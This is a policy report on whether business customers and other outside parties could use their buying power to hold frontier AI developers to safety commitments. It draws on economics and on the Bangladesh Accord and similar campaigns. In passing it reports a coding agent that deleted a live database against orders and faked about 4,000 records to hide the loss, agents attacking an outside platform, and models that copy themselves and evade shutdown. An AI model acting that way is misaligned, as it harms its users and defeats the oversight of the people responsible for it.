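# Which outside powers could hold frontier AI developers to safety commitments

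## Who the frontier developers are and what they could be asked to promise

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Few companies can do this, because it takes billions of dollars, enormous amounts of specialised computing hardware and researchers who are hard to hire. These models write software, help with scientific research and work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little human supervision. Some of the same abilities can be used to break into computer networks, and many experts fear that later models will help people make biological weapons.

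A safety commitment is a specific promise by a developer about testing, security, release, use or outside access. It lowers the risk of serious harm and requires the developer to give something up. Developers make some of these promises unprompted, and governments can impose others by law. Developers also depend on business customers, employees, insurers, public bodies that buy their products, investors, and suppliers of computing power. Any of these could, in principle, refuse to deal with a developer that rejects their conditions. Economists call this countervailing power. It is an open question whether anyone has enough of it to win promises that frontier developers would not otherwise make. The answer depends partly on who the developers are and what they are asked to promise.

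### The developers in December 2026

The leading frontier developers are three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Anthropic now has more revenue than OpenAI. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI told investors it took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Google is hard to compare with them by revenue because AI is one business inside Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

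Market shares depend a good deal on what is counted. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's yearly report on AI in business, counts what companies pay to use models in their own software through an application programming interface (API). Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, instead counts paying firms, using the spending records of American businesses that manage their expenses through Ramp.

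| Developer | Share of business API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | The same a year earlier | Share of firms on Ramp that pay it, October 2026 (Kharazian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 55% | 40% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 27% | 40.6% |
| Google | 9% | 21% | no figure |
| SpaceXAI | no figure | no figure | 6.3% |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its ranking should be checked against other sources. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of chief information officers by another venture capital firm, a16z, puts OpenAI well ahead, with about 56% of spending. But the officers answered before 2026, and Anthropic's sales have multiplied since. In Ramp's data, the two companies are nearly level. Anthropic probably leads in business spending now, though perhaps by less than Menlo's figures suggest. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, is a distant third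 in Ramp's data but gained 2.2 percentage points in one month.

Three companies are often said to supply over 80% of the market. Their shares of API spending add up to 88% in the 2025 edition of the Menlo Ventures survey and 95% in the 2026 edition cited above. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on insuring AI agents, cites the 2025 edition when it says that three providers account for over 80% of "deployments", and warns that a defect at any one of them could hit thousands of businesses at once. Since the survey's shares are of spending, the report's figure most likely describes money rather than deployments. Usage is less concentrated. Menlo Ventures puts open-source models at 4% of spending but 19% of usage, which leaves about 81% of usage for all other models together. Usage is the better measure of the danger from a shared defect, while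 spending is more relevant to who could put financial pressure on whom.

Most of that 19% comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Open-weight developers publish theirs. The best of these developers are Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which are some months behind the three leaders. Their models give customers who want to leave Anthropic or OpenAI an alternative, though a somewhat weaker one. But open-weight developers are also hard to pressure, because people who download a model for free have no payment to withhold, and the developer cannot take the model back.

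### What each developer depends on

An outside party's leverage over a developer is what the developer would lose if that party withheld its money, work, insurance or supplies. It depends on what the developer needs, and the three leading developers do not all need the same things.

Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses. Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many of its contracts let them cut back or leave at short notice. OpenAI began with consumers, who pay for subscriptions and since February 2026 have also seen advertisements, but its president says that businesses now bring in more than half of its sales, as Landymore notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Business spending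 is so concentrated that a few hundred purchasing managers may matter more to the companies than millions of subscribers. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what the two companies earn, and that most of these big spenders are technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital.

Investors supply the rest of the money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it cannot operate for long without them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google can draw on income from its advertising business, so outsiders have less funding to withhold from it.

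The companies differ more in how they get their computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI also rents heavily. Two of Anthropic's suppliers sell models that compete with Claude. Such a supplier could put pressure on Anthropic for reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell what its reasons were.

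Frontier developers compete for the same small pool of researchers and engineers, who can leave and take a company's lead with them. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it outsells OpenAI.

All three developers need legal permission from the United States, where they have their headquarters, and from everywhere else they want to sell. The European Union and some American states have passed laws on frontier models. A government that is also a customer has power over a developer through its budget as well as through law. Trout and colleagues argue that model developers also need insurance, both for their own losses and for claims by people they harm, though insurers have so far written little explicit cover of this kind.

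### What an outsider could ask for

Outsiders could ask for seven main kinds of commitment. Any ranking by cost is partly guesswork, since the same promise can be cheap for one developer and ruinous for another, but a rough order from cheapest to dearest would be this:

1. Protection for staff who speak out. A developer could promise never to enforce a secrecy agreement against an employee who takes a safety concern to a public authority. This costs some legal drafting and, now and then, an embarrassing story. It delays no product.

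2. Incident reporting. A developer could undertake to tell a named public body within three days whenever one of its models breaks into an outside system, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The work is small. The real cost is that a report can bring lawsuits and frighten customers.

3. Testing before release. For example, no model goes on sale until the developer has measured how much it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and has published the result. Developers run many tests already, so what they give up is time before a launch and the freedom to skip a test when a rival has just released something.

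4. Access for external evaluators, meaning organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its practices. A developer could give such a group desks in its offices, access to unreleased models and the right to publish without approval. Now somebody else decides what to look for and what the public hears. There is also some danger of leaks.

5. Security of model weights. The developer could keep the weights on machines from which no single employee can copy them. Strong security needs expensive equipment, and it slows researchers down every day, because they work with the weights all the time. An open-weight developer cannot make this promise for a model it means to publish.

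6. Limits on use. A developer could refuse to let any customer, governments included, use its models for mass surveillance of a population. If nobody wanted to buy that use, the promise would be free. If a large buyer did want it, the developer would lose the contract and perhaps that buyer's goodwill, and a competitor might pick up both.

7. Conditions for delaying or halting development. The developer could promise to stop training more capable models once tests show that its latest one can copy itself to outside computers and evade shutdown, and to resume only when an outside evaluator agrees that the safeguards work.

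The fifth and sixth could swap places, depending on a developer's customers. The seventh is the most expensive for nearly every developer. A company can schedule three weeks of testing, but one that halts until a safety problem is solved does not know when it will start again, and it must keep paying its bills in the meantime. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, much of which it must pay for however little its customers use.

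Income, however, can shrink fast. In October 2026 the average price that firms on Ramp paid for AI output fell by 21% in one month, according to Kharazian, so a developer that couldn't replace an ageing model would be selling a product that loses value every week. Google's share of API spending fell by more than half within a year, which, whatever the cause, gives some idea of how quickly business buyers switch suppliers.

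A halt could also slow a developer's later work, because developers now use their own models to help build the next ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before it sold shares, describes this as the core of the company's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If that is right, a six-month halt could leave a developer more than six months behind, since its rivals would keep getting faster in the meantime. The effect depends largely on what the developer halts. A developer that withholds a finished model from the public but lets staff keep using it for research loses sales but keeps this advantage, which it would give up by stopping training or internal use.

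A halt depends more on other companies for its benefit than the less demanding promises do. A developer that locks up its weights leaves one less set for a thief to take, even if no other developer does the same. But if only one developer halts, a competitor may reach the dangerous capability a few months later, and the developer that stopped will have given up a great deal for a short delay. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That is one commentator's interpretation, but it fits the ranking of burdens above, since Anthropic would be offering the fourth promise unconditionally and the seventh only with conditions.

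A halt that bound every developer at once would hurt each of them much less than halting alone, since none would fall behind the others. A company gives up almost nothing when it signs a conditional promise to halt. The losses come only if the condition is later met, which is also when the company has the most reason to look for a way out.

### Harm to customers and third-party harm

The seven promises do not all protect the same people. Some AI failures hurt the customer who bought the system, and that customer can complain, demand a refund or choose another supplier. Trout and colleagues give the example of a coding agent from the company Replit, which deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss.

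Third-party harm falls on people other than the developer and its contracting partners. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and shuts down the wards. The patients bought nothing from the developer, and the hospital very likely didn't either, so they have no contract to cancel. Such an attack is a realistic possibility. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. The most extreme third-party harms are what they call societal-scale risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon, where the victims could be almost anyone.

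Courts can shift a loss from strangers to a developer's customers. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the passenger who relied on it had no dealings with whoever supplied the underlying software. A court made the airline honour the discount, which gave airlines a financial reason to make sure their chatbots were accurate. Where the law does this reliably, customers who bargain with developers to protect themselves also protect strangers. This works only if the victim can find out who caused the harm and prove it, and if the company that must pay has enough money, which it would not after a very large disaster.

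The distinction between protecting customers and protecting other people applies within single promises as well as between them. Testing before release could mean checking that a model reads contracts accurately, which a law firm would pay for, or checking that it refuses to help with a virus, which matters no more to the law firm than to anyone else. Securing the weights mostly protects third parties, since a thief who runs a stolen copy need not harm any of the developer's customers. Limits on surveillance protect the people a customer would like to watch. A halt makes customers wait longer for a better product, for the sake of people who may never have heard of the developer.

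## How countervailing power works, and the objection that it serves only those who hold it

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term countervailing power in *American Capitalism* (1952). Economists of his time mostly expected competitors to restrain a firm, because a manufacturer who charged too much would lose buyers to one who charged less. Galbraith thought this no longer described much of American industry, where a few giant firms often shared a market and avoided cutting prices. In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001), he argued that a different restraint had developed among the big firms' customers, workers and suppliers. He thought the big firms provoked it themselves, because the people who dealt with them had reason to organise, both to defend themselves against the firms' power and to win a share of their high profits.

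Steel was one of Galbraith's main examples. In the early 1920s American steelworkers still worked twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week, with a twenty-four-hour shift once a fortnight. A customer who disliked a mill's prices could buy elsewhere, but a worker needed a job and usually could not move. Workers eventually formed the United Steel Workers, and the mills lost the power to impose such hours. Galbraith credited the union less to its leaders than to the steel companies, whose power had made it necessary. He found strong unions facing strong corporations in cars, rubber and electrical goods too. Farm labourers had no significant union, because most farmers had no market power and so no extra profits for a union to share. In California, where farms were large, farm workers kept trying to organise.

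Chain stores used the same kind of power against manufacturers. A large retailer could start making a product itself, or buy from only one supplier in return for a lower price. More often, it kept the supplier unsure about the next order. Manufacturers planned their production around these orders, so losing one would hurt them immediately. According to Vance (1954), in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, a hostile review in a Trotskyist journal, Galbraith praised the retailer Sears for buying car tyres at 29 to 40% below the market price. Galbraith thought shoppers would benefit too, because retailers competed with each other and had to keep their own prices low.

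He admitted that opposing power does not always appear. Thousands of small American house builders bought materials in small quantities from powerful suppliers at high prices, and never managed to combine. Buyers also lose their power when demand exceeds supply, since a seller with a queue of customers can ignore any one of them. It is hard to say whether this is true of AI developers. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests a seller's market, but the falling prices in Ramp's data suggest that developers still have to compete for business.

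A seller must also have something to lose. Noll (2004), in *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy*, points out that buyers can extract only profits that exist, but he includes in those profits the money sellers need to recover their fixed costs. A large buyer can offer a price that covers the cost of supplying it but contributes little towards what the seller has already spent on development, and the seller does better to accept than to lose the order. If many buyers do this, some sellers eventually close and the rest offer less variety. Frontier developers spend heavily on a model before they sell access to it, so customers who pay more than it costs to serve them may be able to pressure even a company that loses money overall, as OpenAI does.

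### Stigler's objection

The economist George Stigler replied to Galbraith in "The Economist Plays with Blocs" (1954). According to Friedman's summary in *Friedman on Galbraith and on Curing the British Disease* (1977), Stigler and other critics thought that big business and big labour are sometimes on the same side, since both gain if the company charges consumers more and shares the proceeds with its workers. On this view, a second powerful group makes matters worse for the public, because two groups now want high prices.

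Friedman adds that some of the strongest American unions faced weak employers. Coal companies were small and scattered, and in his account the miners' union ran a cartel on their behalf, keeping prices at a level the companies could not have maintained alone. Galbraith had already conceded that the coal and clothing unions did not fit his theory. He had also described the kind of alliance that worried Stigler, writing in a passage Vance quotes that when demand is very strong, a buyer's best hope may be "to form a coalition with the seller". A union and an employer in that position could agree on higher wages and pass the cost on to customers. Galbraith and Stigler both thought such alliances possible but disagreed about how common they were.

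### Evidence from drugs, groceries and hospitals

Economists have since tested whether large buyers get better terms. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, a short survey of the research, gives good reasons to expect that they do. A large buyer can more credibly threaten to make the product in-house, and a seller who loses a very large order may struggle to sell the goods elsewhere. Early studies compared whole industries and often found that suppliers earned less where their buyers were more concentrated. But industries differ in many other ways, so comparisons within one industry are more informative.

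Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, compared the wholesale prices that chains of four or more drugstores and smaller drugstore businesses paid for 132 antibiotics in the United States between 1992 and 1996. They matched purchases by drug, package, manufacturer and month. Drugstores had no alternative to a drug still under patent, because they had to supply what the doctor had prescribed. For these drugs, the chains paid 0.2% more than the smaller businesses, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The largest discount the chains got on any group of off-patent drugs was 1.7%.

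Hospitals did much better. A hospital can require its doctors to prescribe from a list of approved drugs, so a manufacturer that charges too much may lose all of the hospital's orders. Ellison and Snyder found that hospitals paid about 8% less than drugstores for patented antibiotics and 33% less for brand-name antibiotics that faced generic competition. (These are differences in logarithms; in ordinary percentages, they are about 7% and 28%.) The power to refuse a drug cannot explain the whole gap, since hospitals also paid about 15% less for generics with several manufacturers, which drugstores could refuse too. But the data leave out secret rebates, which hospitals were more likely than drugstores to receive, so hospitals' real discounts may have been larger.

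Ellison and Snyder cite similar evidence from other markets. A 2008 British inquiry found that large grocers got discounts on store-brand goods, which many suppliers could make, but not on the suppliers' own brands. The economist Alan Sorensen found that health insurers gained more from being able to steer patients to cheaper hospitals than from being large. Having an alternative, and being able to make its own people use it, seems to matter more to a buyer than size.

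The evidence mostly favours Stigler on whether countervailing power benefits anyone besides those who hold it. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, reviews the research for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law. She cites studies in which health insurers with large market shares paid hospitals less, but patients' premiums still rose. She concludes that countervailing power reliably helps the parties that hold it but does not reliably lower prices for consumers. Snyder's more neutral survey also calls the benefit to consumers unclear and cites theoretical work in which stronger buyers can cause consumer prices to rise. Kirkwood (2012), in *Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement*, considers many mergers that strengthen large buyers beneficial, but lists ten situations in which such a merger would harm consumers, suppliers or society.

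Much of this seems to depend on competition. Alexander reports that the economists David Dranove, Dov Rothman and David Toniatti found that a merger of two middlemen lowers consumer prices only if their suppliers face little competition, the middlemen's own market is highly competitive, and the two were not close competitors before they merged. If Galbraith's shoppers did get cheaper tyres, it was because Sears was afraid of losing them to another shop.

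These studies are all about prices, so they apply to safety only by analogy. Their findings about the power to refuse probably carry over, since a developer has no more reason than a drug company to fear a customer who cannot leave. But third parties at risk of harm would not benefit the way shoppers do from lower prices. A company that buys AI services competes for customers and may pass some of its gains on to them. It doesn't compete for the patients of a hospital that a criminal might attack with the same model, so the market doesn't push it to bargain for them.

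### A simple model of the bargain

Suppose that some customers ask a developer for a safety commitment and threaten to leave if it refuses. The developer compares the cost of the commitment, C, with what it can expect to lose by refusing. That expected loss is the chance that the customers really leave, p, times the loss if they do, L. The developer agrees if

p × L > C.

Let V be the value of the commitment to the customers, X the cost of leaving, and D the largest price cut they could get with the same threat. They will threaten to leave over the commitment only if V is greater than both X and D. If V is less than X, they would rather stay without the commitment than leave, and a developer that knows this will put p close to zero. If V is less than D, the developer may well believe the threat, but the customers will use it to get a discount instead.

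The model ignores reputation and repeated dealings. It also assumes that customers who leave can find a safer product elsewhere.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has a hundred business customers, and each brings in $1 million a year after the cost of serving it. Its coding agent sometimes deletes customers' data. Testing every new version for this fault would cost the developer $30 million a year and save each customer $600,000 a year. Moving to a competitor would cost each customer $400,000. The developer believes that customers who threaten to leave will do so half the time.

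If one customer threatens to leave, the developer's expected loss is half of $1 million, or $500,000. It will not spend $30 million on the tests to avoid that, though it might offer the customer a discount. If all hundred threaten to leave together, the expected loss is $50 million, so the developer agrees to the tests. The customers have good reason to ask for the tests because together they value them at $60 million, more than the $40 million that leaving would cost or the $50 million discount they could have had instead.

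Now suppose the danger is that criminals will use the model to break into hospitals. Safeguards would again cost the developer $30 million a year and would prevent $500 million a year of expected harm to hospitals and patients. None of the hospitals is a customer. Each of the hundred customers values the safeguards at $20,000, perhaps because its staff might need a hospital one day.

| Who makes the threat, and over which harm | Value of the commitment to them (V) | Cost of leaving (X) | Largest price cut they could get (D) | Cost to the developer (C) |
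|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, deleted data | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $30 million |
| A hundred customers, deleted data | $60 million | $40 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| One customer, attacks on hospitals | $0.02 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $30 million |
| A hundred customers, attacks on hospitals | $2 million | $40 million | $50 million | $30 million |

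Acting together multiplies V, X and D by a hundred and leaves C unchanged. That solves the problem of deleted data, where the only obstacle was that one customer's business was worth too little to the developer. It does not help the hospitals, because a hundred customers would have to spend $40 million on leaving to gain something worth $2 million to them, just as one customer would have to spend $400,000 to gain $20,000, so the developer would not believe their threat to leave. Even if leaving were free, they would do better to ask for the discount.

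In practice customers might ask for both safeguards and a discount. The safeguards would then only have to be worth more to them than the $30 million of discount they gave up. The data tests, worth $60 million to customers, meet that condition, but the hospital safeguards, worth $2 million, still do not. Society would gain from spending $30 million to prevent $500 million of harm, but the people who would gain most have no business with the developer to withdraw.

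Organising is also harder than it looks in the example. More than sixty of the hundred customers have to join before the expected loss exceeds $30 million, and each would prefer to let the others make the threat, because tests of a shared model protect every customer whether or not it took part. Galbraith saw the same problem in farming, in passages quoted by Vance. Farmers who sold their crops through a cooperative had trouble holding back supplies to raise the price, since any farmer who stayed outside could sell at the higher price too. Cooperatives that bought supplies for farmers did better, because they could keep the savings for their members. Customers bargaining over AI might find it easier to win something that only members receive, such as compensation for lost data, than a safer model for everybody.

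Several things could make a group care more about third-party harm than these hundred customers do. A court might make customers pay for damage their AI systems cause, as happened to Air Canada. An insurer that covers such damage has to pay the claims. Employees may refuse to build something they think is dangerous, even if it would never harm them. Alexander, who is otherwise sceptical, says consumers almost never act together well enough to hold market power, except when the federal government acts for them. A government's citizens include many of the possible victims, so it has more reason than a company to count the whole $500 million. Strangers can also benefit by accident, for instance if a bank insists on strict security at a developer to protect the bank's own data and the same measures make the model's weights harder to steal.

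### Five tests for an outside power

Under the model, a group can hold a developer to a safety commitment only if it passes five tests. It may pass them all for one commitment but not for another.

1. Leverage. The developer must expect to lose more by refusing than the commitment would cost it. Protection for staff who speak out costs so little that a modest threat may be enough, while a halt to development would take a very large one.

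2. Credible exit. The group must be able to leave at a price that it would really pay, and the developer must know this. A customer that already runs a second developer's model alongside the first is in a much better position than one that has built all its software around a single model. It need not leave entirely, since moving half its work would also hurt.

3. Organisation. Enough members must act together to put the necessary money, work or supplies at risk, even though each would gain by letting the others take the trouble. A government department or a large cloud company may be big enough to do this alone. It still has to get its own divisions to comply, as hospitals do with their doctors.

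4. An interest in safety. The commitment must be worth more to the group than the money or other favours that it could get with the same threat. Commercial partners will often pass this test for harm that they would suffer themselves. They are likely to fail it for third-party harm, unless the law, an insurance contract or their own conscience makes that harm matter to them.

5. Ability to check compliance. The group must be able to find out whether the developer keeps its promise. This is easy with a price cut, which appears on the next invoice, and harder with a promise to test a model properly. Doubt lowers the value of a promise and so makes a discount more attractive. In the example, each customer valued the data tests at $600,000 and could have had a $500,000 discount instead. If it thought that the chance of the developer really running the tests was less than five in six, it would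 do better to take the discount.

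## The case for business customers and consumers

Customers have leverage over a frontier developer because their payments are most of its income. If businesses still supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, they paid it about $13.6 billion. Suppose customers responsible for a tenth of this, or $1.36 billion, threatened to leave unless Anthropic let external evaluators examine its unreleased models. Even if Anthropic saw only a one-in-ten chance that they would leave, it would expect to lose $136 million in revenue a quarter by refusing, which is probably far more than hosting the evaluators would cost.

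A company that loses a customer normally saves the cost of serving that customer. Anthropic might save little, because much of its computing bill is fixed. It would lose less if other customers were waiting for the spare capacity, and they may be, because its sales are growing fast.

The customers who matter most are also few. Many can leave at short notice, and OpenAI and Google sell models that can do much of the same work as Anthropic's. So a few hundred companies could, in principle, agree on a list of safety commitments and buy only from developers that accept it. Buyers in other industries have imposed similar terms on their suppliers, though usually because others pressured them to.

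### The Accord on factory safety in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The Western brands that dominated the industry pressed factories for low prices and fast delivery, and many factory owners saved money on safety. The brands sent auditors, but the audits did not prevent the collapse. *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (Croucher, Houssart and colleagues, 2018) reports that an audit company working for a large North American brand had examined Rana Plaza in 2011 and 2012.

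Unions and campaigners publicly pressured clothing brands, first H&M and then its competitors, according to WSR Network (2017), which promotes agreements between workers and the companies at the top of supply chains. In May 2013 about 40 brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by International Accord, the body that now runs the scheme.

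Each brand promised the unions that it would make its suppliers admit independent engineers and carry out repairs by set dates. It also had to pay prices that made the repairs affordable, let the Accord publish what the engineers found, and stop buying from any factory that refused to comply. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the decision. The factories signed nothing with the unions, but they complied because their customers had promised to stop buying from them if they didn't.

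In 2016 the two global federations brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to get factories repaired on time or to make the repairs affordable. The brands argued that the tribunal in The Hague could not hear the cases because the Accord's committee had split evenly over them. The tribunal disagreed, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work in supply chains. Croucher and colleagues note that after the unions filed the case, one of this brand's suppliers went from completing about 50% of its repairs to more than 90% within a year.

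The Accord had $11 million a year to spend on checking and employed 94 engineers. By 2017 factories had corrected 79% of the hazards found in the first inspections, according to *Bangladesh Accord* (2017), a progress report by Clean Clothes Campaign, International Labor Rights Forum, Maquila Solidarity Network and Worker Rights Consortium, all of which had helped create the agreement. Brands had to drop 64 factories, and if one factory lost its eligibility, so did all the others with the same owner. But most factories had missed deadlines, and only about a hundred out of 1,649 had finished every repair or said they had. Much of the remaining work was expensive, such as installing sprinklers, and some brands had not helped pay for it.

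Those expensive repairs still lag behind the rest. The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, took over the inspections in 2020. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories. By June 2026, the council's inspectors had confirmed repairs for 81% of all these hazards, but for only a little over half of those involving fire alarms or fire-suppression systems.

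Brands might have achieved some of this without the unions. Walmart, Gap and other companies set up and controlled a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. According to LSE Blogs, both schemes had independent inspections and robust enforcement. Croucher and colleagues rate the Alliance much lower, because its brands could choose their own inspectors and decided what to report.

The reforms after Rana Plaza may also have cost some workers money. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, writing on VoxEU, compared garment workers with workers in similar industries. Garment workers' conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but an early rise in women's wages had turned into a 25% fall by 2016, perhaps because factories were recovering their costs. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, agrees that the Accord changed how brands behaved over building safety, but finds that they kept pressing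 factories for lower prices. An AI developer under similar pressure might also cut back on anything its customers had not thought to put in the contract.

### Tomato farms and card payments

Farm labourers, who in Galbraith's account had no significant union, found a similar way to use other people's buying power. In 2001 the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, an organisation of Florida farmworkers, began a campaign to turn consumers against large food companies that bought from abusive farms. By 2010 nearly a dozen of these companies had signed binding agreements. The agreements had no effect on Florida's farms at first, because the tomato growers refused to cooperate, but late that year more than 90% of the growers in the main trade group joined together in what became the Fair Food Program.

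Its rules resemble the Accord's. Fourteen large buyers pay a small premium that goes to the workers, and they must stop buying from any grower that the programme suspends. Auditors interview at least half of the workers present on a farm, and workers can report problems by telephone at any hour. According to the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025), growers scored an average of 54 out of 100 for compliance when they joined and 83 two seasons later. The programme has suspended growers only eight times in thirteen seasons. Six of those suspensions came in the first three seasons, and there have been none since 2019. The council, which monitors the farms itself, believes the threat of suspension is now enough to make growers comply. The lack of suspensions could also mean that the council has become lenient, though it still investigates a few hundred complaints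 in most years.

The programme has had much less success in recruiting farms. ProPublica describes Pacific, a large tomato grower that adopted the programme's reforms and remained profitable, as an exception in an industry that mostly resists them. More than two dozen farms joined recently, but they did so after the United States Department of Agriculture offered subsidies. Fourteen buyers were enough to discipline the growers who sold to them, but they had little influence over other growers.

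Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have leverage over nearly every merchant, because few can afford to refuse cards. In 2006 the networks set up a council to oversee common rules for protecting card details, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. They left enforcement to the banks that process each merchant's payments. Visa threatened to fine these banks up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline in 2007, according to Digital Transactions. It also reserved its best rates for merchants that complied, which eWeek reported could save the largest of them $10 million to $20 million a year. The fines came to at most $300,000 a year per merchant, so the discount was probably the main incentive. Visa (2008) announced that the share of its largest American merchants with proven compliance had risen from 12% in March 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007.

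Later figures are much worse, though they come from Verizon and may not be comparable with Visa's. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite a Verizon report in which full compliance fell from 43.4% of organisations in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. They consider the last drop temporary, because organisations were preparing for a new version of the rules. A plausible reason they give for weak compliance is that a bank that punishes a shop may lose it as a client. (Their comparison with privacy laws is less convincing, since they infer compliance with two of those laws from how rarely anyone is punished.) Sullivan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, adds in *Controlling Security Risk and Fraud in Payment Systems* (2014) that the companies able to fix a security weakness are often not the ones that suffer when thieves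 exploit it. In late 2013 a breach at one large retailer exposed 40 million cards.

In all three cases a stronger company imposed the rules on weaker ones. Few customers have that kind of power over Anthropic or OpenAI. The campaigns that led to the Accord and the Fair Food Program are a better model for AI, because garment workers and tomato pickers had little power of their own and still won binding promises from some of the world's largest companies.

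### The advertisers' boycott of Facebook

Customers put direct pressure on a dominant company in 2020, when more than 1,000 businesses agreed not to advertise on Facebook during July. Civil rights groups had called for the boycott to protest how Facebook handled hate speech. Facebook had over 9 million advertisers. The 100 largest together supplied only about 16% of its revenue, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020).

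Most of Facebook's hundred largest advertisers kept buying ads during the July 2020 boycott. Hsu and Lutz (2020), in *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*, give estimates that the top hundred spent 12% less that month than the top hundred had a year earlier. Nine of them formally cut back, and their combined spending fell from $26.2 million to $507,500. That loss of about $26 million was roughly 0.1% of Facebook's $21.5 billion revenue that quarter. Revenue was 22% higher than a year earlier, helped by small businesses that had moved their sales online during the pandemic.

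Abril (2020) reports in *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago* that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told staff the advertisers would be back "soon enough". Many did return, but Verizon, Coca-Cola and a few others stayed away for months, and Microsoft cut its spending from about $5.1 million a month to almost nothing. Lego left Facebook but kept buying advertisements on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Facebook tightened its rules that autumn, including by banning Holocaust denial. The boycott may have contributed, but civil rights groups and others had also been pressing for such changes, and Facebook itself decided what to concede.

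The Accord worked better partly because its threat was more credible. Brands that signed had to leave any factory that refused repairs, whereas the Facebook boycott's organisers had asked advertisers to stay away for only one month. The Accord's engineers also told each factory exactly what to fix and returned to check, while the advertisers had no agreed way to judge when Facebook had done enough. Because so many brands signed together, a factory that skipped its repairs could not easily win orders by undercutting a safe one. The card rules were binding too, but the people who had to enforce them could lose business by doing so.

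However, the factories and Facebook differed in more than whether their customers used contracts or boycotts. A factory may depend on a few brands for most of its orders, but no single advertiser mattered much to Facebook. Even if those nine companies had signed a binding agreement to stay away until inspectors were satisfied, Facebook would have lost only a tiny fraction of its revenue. Frontier developers are more like the factories, since a few customers supply most of their business income.

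### Whether AI customers can leave

Business customers seem willing to switch developers, judging by how much Google's share of API spending fell and Anthropic's rose within a year. Those shares partly reflect where new spending went, so they overstate how many companies switched. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, the head of one technology company, Mill, calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential" for developers and thinks some open models are as good as the expensive ones.

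Menlo Ventures' figures for open-source models, 19% of usage but 4% of spending, imply that businesses pay more than five times as much per unit of usage for other models. The figures may overstate the gap, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines pays for the machines rather than the model. But businesses still use the more expensive models for about four-fifths of their AI work, presumably because they think the cheaper ones would be a poor replacement for much of it. A threat to switch to an open-weight model would therefore often be a bluff.

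A company that already uses two developers' models can more credibly threaten to leave one, because it can shift work to the other without rebuilding its software. Market shares do not measure how many companies do this. Switching may also become harder. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that developers are embedding their products deep in customers' operations, and could use what they learn there to improve their models and eventually compete with those customers. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether developers are doing this. They also think that developers could not force customers to share data if several developers stayed level at the frontier, or if open-weight models came close.

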